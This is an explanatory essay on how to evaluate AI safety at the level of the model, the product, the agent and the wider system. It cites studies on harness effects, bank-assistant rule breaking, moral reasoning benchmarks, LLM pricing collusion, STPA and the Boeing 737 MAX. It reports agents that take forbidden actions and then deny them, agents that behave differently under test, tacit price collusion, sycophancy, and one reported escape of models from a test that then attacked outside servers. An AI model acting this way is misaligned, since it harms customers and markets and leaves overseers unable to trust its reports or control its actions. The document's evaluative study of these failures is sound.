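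Li and Zhao (2026) make a similar distinction for agents in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. Refusal is appropriate when the output itself is harmful. When an agent deletes a record, the harm depends on whether the user authorized the deletion, and the model may not be able to tell that from the text it sees.

### The same model, alone and in a product

Wang and colleagues measured how far a model's results carry over to the product built on it. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and to the closest matching API models. They asked each question five times, sent the paired prompts within seconds of each other, and switched off personalisation and, where possible, web search and other tools.

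All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Six of the nine benchmarks test general ability, so that average is not a safety result. The largest gap was in sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The researchers tested this with posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, pairing each post with a version that reversed who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the writer both times is sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode 19 points worse.

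Models' rankings also changed between the API and the website. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 per cent to 91.5) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9). The rank correlation between API and website, where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated orders, averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent, but only 0.11 on one where they all fell between about 92 and 96.

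An important weakness of the study is that the companies do not reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so some of the gap may come from the website and the API using different versions of the model. When the researchers added published copies of the companies' system prompts to the API queries, the average gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4 on the systems they could test this way.

Other studies found that products can do better or worse than the API, so evaluators can't correct for the difference by subtracting a few points. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat product. With ChatGPT-5, the product was slightly worse. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*,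 Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) found ChatGPT 2 to 3 points less accurate than the API on two safety benchmarks, but on one of them the order reversed when they turned on web search.

Gringras did a similar comparison with harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. Six models answered four safety benchmarks directly and inside three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored responses. Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Splitting the question usually removed the multiple-choice options, so part of the drop may reflect a change in the test rather than a less safe model. This harness also affected some models in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points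 and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

None of those benchmarks gave the model anything dangerous to do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models simulated tools for jobs such as wiring money and changing grades. With tools available, the models made unsafe tool calls in response to between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The tool versions of the requests were worded differently and named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

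Comparing what a model says with what it does in a single run avoids that problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted 219 cases in which a model refused a request in its final message after already attempting the forbidden action, even with instructions to check authorisation first. A tester who scored only the final message would have recorded all of these cases as safe.

### Which claims can a component test support?

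A component test can support a claim about the component under stated conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives an example from driving, the claim that a model's forecasts of where pedestrians will be are calibrated over three seconds on city routes excluded from its training. The claim specifies the output, time span and setting, but does not establish whether the car will brake.

A test can also show that a bare model can complete a dangerous task, which means anyone with unrestricted access can use it for that task. If the model fails, it may still succeed when someone adds tools or a better harness. A developer who uses a capability threshold should therefore treat the bare model's score as a minimum.

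Comparisons between models carry over less reliably. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) gave models documents to read before they answered and found that this produced new unsafe answers but left the models' safety ranking mostly unchanged. Wang and colleagues' results suggest trusting such a ranking only when the scores are far apart. A buyer can reasonably reject a model that scores far below the others, but shouldn't choose between two models based on a one-point difference.

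Testing a component on its own cannot establish the product's failure rate. Palia and colleagues argue that a product may share a model's tendency to fail, but the model's measured failure rate and the conclusion about its safety may not apply to the product. Access controls may stop a bad output from doing harm, and a new tool may create a failure that the model's testers never looked for. To apply a test result to the product, the evaluator has to list what changed between the test and the product, explain why those changes don't affect the result, and test again where that explanation is weak.

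The test also cannot show how well a part must perform to pass, because that depends on the larger system's requirements, as *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* points out. The maker of the hospital's model can report that a particular version converted units correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 test cases. Whether ten errors are too many depends on how many doses the hospital gives and whether a pharmacist checks them.

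## When is the agent the right unit to evaluate?

A model produces text, which doesn't affect a patient or bank account until software acts on it. The agent is the smallest unit that includes that software. It also holds credentials, so it can follow or break a rule such as "refund no more than 50 euros without asking a supervisor".

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tests conduct of this kind in a simulated retail bank. Its AI assistants could call 13 tools that made changes, such as refunding a fee or blocking a card. They had to follow a manual that mostly paraphrased European Union rules on credit, payments, investments, personal data and money laundering. In a typical failure, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit. The assistant processed the withdrawal, but when the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the limit had passed and it could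 not process the request.

Anyone who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. Of the 287 episodes in which an assistant broke a rule, 26 per cent included a similar denial. The figure is approximate because language models did the labelling and the customer's second message, which Huyut scripted, may have invited the denial. But the action log shows what happened to the loan, and evaluators can get that log only by testing the agent.

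It is also convenient to fix problems at the level of the agent. If an assistant issues refunds it shouldn't, the bank can withdraw the assistant's access to the refund tool the same day, without retraining the model or reorganising the branch.

### One model in five harnesses

Huyut ran each of four open-weight models in five harnesses on the same 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 episodes. An episode counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. The table shows the percentage of correct episodes for the model that varied most, the model that varied least, and all four together.

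| Harness | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | All four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software looks everything up first, and the model returns one decision | 91.7 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| The model calls tools one at a time, with the manual in its prompt | 89.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| The same loop, but the model must search for the relevant rule | 82.1 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| The same loop, plus 80 harmless notes on the customer's history | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
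| The same loop, plus a second copy of the model that can block actions and messages | 93.6 | 89.7 | 92.1 |

The Qwen model ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference to the DeepSeek model. A test of whether the harness's effect differs between models fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), so the pattern needs to be replicated.

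The detailed results suggest how a harness changes an agent's conduct. Agents broke a rule in 17.1 per cent of episodes when the search returned no relevant section of the manual, and in 10.3 per cent when it returned one. The customer notes raised violations from 9.6 to 11.1 per cent, although they contained nothing harmful. The reviewer cut violations to 6.4 per cent without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. The reviewer, a copy of the model, did not help with the 14-day limit, probably because it miscounts days in the same way, and no harness fixed violations of rules that depend on dates.

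These models were medium-sized and had their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger ones might count days correctly and depend less on the harness. Harnesses also seem to matter little on average. In the safety benchmarks that Gringras ran, the harness explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent.

A model can have similar average success rates in two harnesses but succeed on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared a Qwen model in two harnesses on 570 tasks. The outcome differed on 134 tasks, nearly a quarter of the total. The model succeeded on 75 of these only in one harness and on 59 only in the other, so its overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Some of the differences in outcome are due to chance, since each verdict rested on three attempts. Still, a company that needs one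 particular task done safely can't rely on the average.

### Judging conduct against a role

One way to evaluate an agent is to write down its job and check whether the agent stays within it. Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent a standard operating procedure like those given to human operators. It lists the tools and targets the agent may use, the actions it must not take, when it must stop or ask for help, what it must verify, and which actions need a person's confirmation. Huyut's manual contains most of these kinds of rules. The assistant may process a withdrawal within 14 days but must never handle a mortgage, must check the customer's identity first, and must pass larger refunds to a supervisor.

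The evaluator then compares the log with the procedure and counts as failures both forbidden actions taken and required actions omitted. If omissions weren't counted, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. The method doesn't require a theory of the agent's mind, and people with different ethical views can apply it and get the same result.

However, its result is only as good as the role. If a lender's procedure tells an agent to offer more credit to people who already can't repay, an agent that complies will pass. Nobody can list in advance every case where an agent should break a rule, either. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) give the example of a driverless car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule, which we would want it to do.

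Dyrkolbotn and colleagues distinguish two ways for a machine to meet an ethical expectation. It does so implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate the expectation, and explicitly if it relies on its own judgement. An implicit agent that fails is defective, like a toaster that electrocutes someone. For an explicit agent, a developer can't guarantee that a given action will never occur, only that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. If a robot floor cleaner that is an explicit agent pushes a toddler down the stairs, they say it has done something wrong unless it has a good excuse.

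Ordinary code can count 14 days, so a bank should put that rule in the harness, where the agent can't override it, and test the code. It is harder to write code that decides whether a customer is in financial difficulty, so the bank depends on the agent's judgement for that.

### Judging moral reasoning

The other way to evaluate an agent is to assess its judgement directly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), drawing on work by Haas and colleagues, separates moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). A model can imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Competence matters because it should carry over to untested situations. But the meaning of "competence" is disputed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points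 out that current models lack it if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) measured five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information is needed. Members of the public compared pairs of answers without a marking scheme. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, all six models did at least as well as lay people on every skill. The team then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than lay people at identifying the morally relevant features.

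The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. They did this in both rounds, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. More surprisingly, professional philosophers scored no higher than lay people. Either philosophical training adds little to these skills or the public can't recognise what it adds.

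Later results are more favourable. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this scoring is unfair because nobody asked the models for a complete list of considerations. On 100 of the dilemmas, free-form answers from three leading models scored between 68 and 72 per cent. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write checklists instead, their checklists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included.

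That shows wide moral knowledge, but Llama 3.2, a very small model with 3 billion parameters, covered 81 per cent. If a model that small does nearly as well as the leading ones, writing a checklist is probably a poor test of the harder skill of weighing the items on it. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), irrelevant details changed how many features eight models listed but had little effect on their moral content. This is a better result than Kilov and colleagues', though it measures the consistency of the answers more than their quality.

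All these tests measured written analysis. None observed a model carrying out a task such as cancelling a loan, and none measured character in the ordinary sense of a settled tendency to act well, even when it is inconvenient. Huyut's agents often stated the 14-day rule correctly just after breaking it. For now, a role-based test is the better basis for deciding which permissions to grant. Tests of moral reasoning can help a company decide how much discretion to give the agent in cases the rules don't cover.

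### Which agent is it?

Suppose a bank's assistant wrongly processes a late withdrawal on Monday and another on Thursday, for different customers. Whether the second is a repeat offence depends on what "the assistant" refers to.

| The agent is | The second withdrawal is a repeated offence if | After an update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | The same model made both errors, even in different banks' products | Evidence survives a new prompt but not retraining |
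| One running instance | Both happened in the same run | Evidence doesn't carry over, because each run is a new agent |
| The configured product | The same combination of model, prompt and tools made both errors | Any change makes a new version, and testers must repeat the tests it affects |
| A team of instances | The same team made both errors, whichever member acted | The team keeps its record if one member is replaced, but testers must check how the new members work together |

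The idea of a single continuing agent is weaker for software than for people. In the pricing experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), every decision was a separate call to a language model with no memory of the previous one. The only continuity came from the plans and insights that the model wrote down in each call, which the software put into the next prompt. The prompt described these notes as files written by "a previous copy of yourself".

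A team can have an identity of its own. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) describes one view of an organisation as a collective entity, represented by a group of agents but not identical to that group. Huyut's reviewer harness was a small team in this sense, with one copy of the model proposing an action and another approving it. If both copies miscount the days, it makes little sense to attribute the error only to the copy that carried out the action.

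The bank should tie its test results to a specific configuration and its record of incidents to the product, across all configurations. Pan and colleagues hold that test results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested, and that developers should document every change to a prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. But if the incident record also restarted with each configuration, a company could clear it by rewording the prompt. Treating each instance as a separate agent would also distort the record, because a million identical errors would count as a million first offences.

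Who else needs to know about an incident depends on its cause. The date errors occurred in every harness, so another bank that uses the same model should hear about them. A violation that followed a failed search mainly concerns banks whose agents have to search for the rules.

Agents that keep notes make this harder because they change without anyone releasing an update. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change that a system makes to itself as a new version and retest it. Developers can't retest after every note about a customer, so they have to decide in advance how much change should trigger a new test.

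### Does good conduct in tests carry over?

An agent that does well in a test may still do badly at work. Huyut's first pilot used a shorter manual and a single message from each customer, which stated how many days had passed. Agents got at least 97 per cent of the cases right in every harness. Huyut then lengthened the manual to 40 sections, replaced day counts with calendar dates, combined several requests in one message and had the customer push back. With the same models and harnesses, average accuracy fell to between 87 and 92 per cent. A bank that had stopped after the pilot would have approved agents that could not reliably apply the 14-day limit.

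The best reply is to make the test resemble the job, which is easier with an agent than with a bare model because the tester can use the real tools and instructions. But real customers will still do things that no tester thought of, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. After release, the bank can keep checking the action log and limit what the agent can do in a single step, so that an error the test missed costs 50 euros rather than 50,000.

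### Does judging the agent excuse its makers?

*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main argument against holding agents accountable is that developers and others involved in the design will use them as scapegoats. The counterargument is that agents learn from the people and surroundings they encounter, and may then behave in ways their developers could not have predicted.

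That counterargument may reduce a developer's blame for a particular surprise, but someone still chose to release a system that would keep changing. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said "'The model did it' is not compliance" about companies that don't understand their pricing software.

Evaluating an agent doesn't require blaming it. If the assistant breaks more rules when it has to search for them, an evaluator can trace the problem to whoever decided to leave the manual out of the prompt. To keep an inquiry from stopping at the agent, an evaluation report can name the person who approved each permission and instruction. Frasheri and colleagues also describe a proposal that agents digitally sign their requests to one another, so that no agent can later deny having made a request.

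The law may have trouble with agents that rely on their own judgement. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think ordinary product liability suits implicit agents, whose failures are defects, but not explicit ones. Making someone strictly liable for whatever an explicit agent does would ensure that victims are paid, but the researchers worry that it would also discourage companies from developing such agents and shield the technology from close scrutiny when something goes wrong.

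### Well-behaved agents and high prices

The most serious objection is that every agent can keep to its role while the result is bad for everyone else. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It could not message its rival and did not know that the rival was a computer. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or punishing price cuts.

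With unit costs of 1, firm 1's sales in each round were

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. At that price each firm earns about 22 per round. If both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose, each earns about 34. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns about 41 that round and leaves the rival with 17. High prices therefore last only if each firm expects a price cut to cost it more later.

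Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One ended by warning the agent not to undermine profitability, and the other by mentioning that lower prices usually increase sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, it set higher prices, so such notes can raise prices even though they were rare. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

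Later experiments reproduced the effect but showed that it depends on the conditions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the design with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, though few reached the monopoly price. With the second prompt, only 29 per cent ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

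*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival. Three patient agents raised prices by 36 per cent, but five raised them by only 3 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

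The harness can also change how an agent behaves. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round from a full history that included their rivals' prices. Other agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. These agents moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and the prompt will miss part of the cause.

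A test of a single agent can catch some misconduct in a market. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to its rivals. A rule against discussing prices with competitors would prohibit those messages, and they would appear in the log. Fish and colleagues' agents sent no such messages and only set their own prices, as they were assigned to do.

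An evaluator could also test a pricing agent against copies of itself. But the result would depend on how many sellers there are, how patient they are and what they know about one another, which are facts about the market. Garra's attempts to bring prices down are further evidence that the market affects the result. A warning in the agents' prompts reduced the overcharging but did not end it. Deducting expected legal damages from their profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random lowered them further.

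## Why evaluate the whole system, and where does it end?

The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment each kept to their role, and the harm came from how they responded to each other. Systems safety is a branch of engineering that deals with accidents of this kind. Nancy Leveson, its best-known theorist, holds that safety depends on how a system's parts interact and on whether anything keeps those interactions within safe limits. An accident can therefore happen even when every part meets its specification.

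### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to slow its descent with engines and shut them off as soon as it touched down. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, yet nobody included them in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software mistook the false signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

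In their other memorable case, which involved no deaths, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Traditional hazard analysis would have been poorly suited to both cases. It divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them, and if their interactions can be examined two at a time. These conditions hold well enough for an object's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces, and they held well enough for many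 older electromechanical machines. They don't hold for a car whose lock works correctly until the car is driven onto a boat.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. If every airline flew whenever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock. Air traffic controllers prevent this by giving instructions, watching what happens and giving new ones. An inspector could examine each aircraft in its hangar and not learn whether it will be far enough from the others in flight.

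This view also changes which repairs people consider. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Pilots can tell that a real aircraft has stopped by the slight dip of its nose. The simulator didn't show this dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but the best repair was to the software.

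### STPA on a hospital ward

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It can be illustrated with the earlier example of the hospital ward where an AI assistant recommends paracetamol doses, though a real analysis would be much longer.

The analysts first ask everyone with a stake in the ward which losses they want to prevent. One is that a patient dies or is injured, and another is that a patient suffers pain the ward could have relieved. Without the second, the analysis would favour an assistant that never recommends anything.

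They then list the hazards, the states of the ward that could lead to those losses. Here there are two:

- H1: a patient has received more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours.
- H2: a patient in pain goes without a dose that the limits allow.

Like the losses, neither hazard mentions a component such as the assistant. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "no patient may receive more than 4 grams in 24 hours". The analysts add constraints for when prevention fails, for example that staff must discover an overdose in time to treat it.

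The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set the dosing rules and decide which records to connect. The assistant reads the ward's record and recommends doses to the nurse, who gives them to the patient and enters them in that record. The emergency department also gives doses, but no arrow runs from its record to the assistant. The diagram shows this gap before anyone has tested the model. An arrow from the assistant to the nurse means only that the recommendation can reach the nurse, not that the nurse will follow it.

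The analysts then look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts state the circumstances in which each applies.

| How the action can be unsafe | The assistant's recommendation | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | It recommends nothing to a patient in pain who is well below the limit | H2 |
| Given | It recommends 1 gram to a patient who has had 3.5 grams in 24 hours | H1 |
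| Too early, too late or out of order | It recommends a dose at 5 p.m. that would be within the limit only after 6 p.m. | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply to a tablet, but would apply to a drip | H1 or H2 |

The circumstances must be the real ones. It would be a mistake to write "the assistant recommends 1 gram when it believes the patient has had 1.5 grams", because the false belief is a possible cause and belongs in the last step.

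In that step, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to scenarios that could explain it. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. If the assistant's count leaves out two 1-gram doses that the patient received in the emergency department, it totals 1.5 grams instead of 3.5, and the assistant recommends another dose. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains the lander's crash in the same way. A false touchdown signal made the process model show that the craft was on the ground, which led to the command that disabled the thrusters. Analysts also look for scenarios in which the controller is right but the harm still happens, such as when the assistant advises waiting but a nurse gives the dose because of an old paper chart.

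Each scenario suggests a requirement. The hospital could connect the two records, or the assistant could decline to recommend a dose for any patient who has come through the emergency department. The second option is cheaper but would leave some patients in pain, which is H2, so the analysts have to repeat the analysis.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, in less time and for less money. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook gives no figures, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA covers the worst case but does not estimate its likelihood.

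The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that every added control makes a system more complex and so creates new ways for it to fail. He called the resulting accidents "normal". Leveson replies that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it, but that removing the hazard altogether is better still. For example, connecting the two records adds a link that can break, whereas a single record for the whole hospital would remove the gap.

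### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. The most detailed official account of the aircraft's design is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to modify its existing 737 into the 737 MAX instead of designing a new aircraft. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so the larger new ones had to be mounted further forward and higher up. When the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), thrust could now push the nose up further, which increased the risk of a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the control column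 also felt slacker than the regulations allowed. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then settled on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushes the nose down. In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor gave a false high reading for the angle of attack, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

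Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of the 737's existing speed trim system, which made a failure look manageable. A 2014 internal email rated a failure "minor" if the crew received a warning and "major" if they didn't. Boeing had already considered a separate warning light and eventually rejected it because it planned to use the speed trim light instead. The separate light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated wrongly, but it would at least have told pilots that MCAS existed. According to AirInsight, Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

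At the level of the aircraft, the failure was much more serious. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and it could activate repeatedly. The FAA (2021) lists these as the first two safety issues in the summary of its own review. Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft was unfamiliar with both features when he approved the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of technical experts, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS was not evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted, as Reuters reported.

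The design also relied on pilots to counter a malfunction in software that most of them had never heard of. In March 2016, hours after senior managers approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not respond in time. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, and that no rule required Boeing to disclose the test.

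The regulator, the FAA, was part of the system too. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the House committee concluded that the regulations must be badly flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. But the panel found that the FAA had failed to apply some of its own rules, as DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports, and if so, better rules would not have been enough.

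In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs use the case as a lesson for AI. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. In their account, Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence, and didn't tell pilots about key differences between the two versions.

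The official investigations support much of this. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The House committee also confirms that Boeing kept pilots uninformed. But the committee calls the argument about speed trim, not the one about the tanker, a "central tenet" of Boeing's case. Kroll and colleagues cite an academic article, rather than an investigation, for the tanker argument. The word "suppress" also needs care, because the committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, though it accuses the company of playing the system down and withholding the simulator result. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had called it new.

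The sensors did fail, so the case is also not a pure example of an accident without a failed part. MCAS also broke Boeing's own requirement that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. A careful traditional analysis might have caught the reliance on one sensor, and part of the FAA's remedy was simply to require data from two, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports. Kroll and colleagues use Boeing to illustrate bad incentives and cite Chernobyl for the claim that safe components can make an unsafe system. The 737 MAX is best used to show that the seriousness of a component's failure depends on what surrounds it. The same false reading would have mattered much less in an aircraft that compared two sensors, with a crew who knew what MCAS was.

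### What a benchmark score describes

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers repeat the mistake of judging a system by its parts when they treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety. A score for fairness, robustness or alignment describes how a model responds to a set of inputs. It is a property of a component, in the same sense as the accuracy of a sensor. They accept that such properties are necessary for responsible design but deny that they establish safety. (The earlier dispute over whether safety is a model property concerned misuse; this argument covers accidents and everyday harms as well.)

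Kroll and colleagues argue that calling a large language model one component only hides the many inputs, parts and human choices that went into it, even if the model does so many jobs that it could be seen as nearly the whole system. Those inputs, parts and choices still interact, but an evaluator can no longer see the interactions separately.

Their clearest example is a model that American health services used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias, but predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because a model can predict costs accurately for every group and still direct care to the wrong people.

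Better performance can even increase harm. If a government uses face recognition for oppressive surveillance, a more accurate model makes that surveillance more effective.

Kroll and colleagues also worry about who gets the blame when developers certify only part of a system. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the hospital can blame the nurse who was supposed to check it. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. People who watch automation instead of controlling it tend to lose track of what is happening, so a human check may be much weaker than it looks on a diagram.

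Their remedy is largely organisational. They question the use of a voluntary safety test if managers routinely release products that fail it. Large technology companies already do better with the reliability of their websites. Engineers agree in advance how much failure is acceptable and can delay new features if a service exceeds that amount. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An evaluator could ask whether an AI company has a similar process, starting with whether a failed safety test has ever delayed a release.

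Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" and from hypothetical future inventions as a distraction. In the July 2026 incident, models escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and attacked another company's servers. Systems safety can easily handle that case by treating the laboratory as the system and a capable model with a route out as the hazard. Systems safety methods work just as well on a system nobody has built yet, and Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis at the concept stage.

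### Traffic, users and society

Much of the ethics of self-driving cars concerns what one car should do in an emergency. But suppose two cars are heading straight for each other, and one maker programs its cars to always swerve left while the other programs its cars to always swerve right. Because the cars face opposite directions, both end up on the same side of the road and collide. Each rule would have worked if every car had used it, and each car would pass a test against a stationary obstacle. Whether a swerving rule is safe therefore depends on the rules that other cars in traffic follow.

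Other effects don't involve a collision. If navigation software sends every car down the same quiet street to save two minutes, the children who live there lose a safe place to cross, even if each car drives perfectly. An evaluation of the traffic would also have to consider pedestrians, cyclists and people who still drive themselves, none of whom chose the software.

*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) treats autonomous cars as socio-technical systems and examines them in three contexts: where people use them, where companies design, build and maintain them, and where authorities oversee them. Its list of requirements ranges from reliable sensors to jobs and legislation. This wider view adds considerations but does not settle how to weigh them. When the three researchers independently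 ranked the requirements for different kinds of robot, their rankings differed with their perspectives and experience.

The most influential wider framework for chatbots and image generators comes from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They illustrate its three layers with misinformation. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the users are and whether the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on public knowledge or trust in the media, which may depend on whether a society has good fact-checkers.

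The layers have no fixed order, and evaluators can work on all three at once. A result at one layer may help them decide what to look for at another. For example, if a chatbot serves some groups of users worse than others, those groups may be disadvantaged across a whole economy. Some harms can be detected only across a population because they are too small to see in any one conversation. The systemic layer can also include local effects, such as an AI tool's effect on how one clinic provides care.

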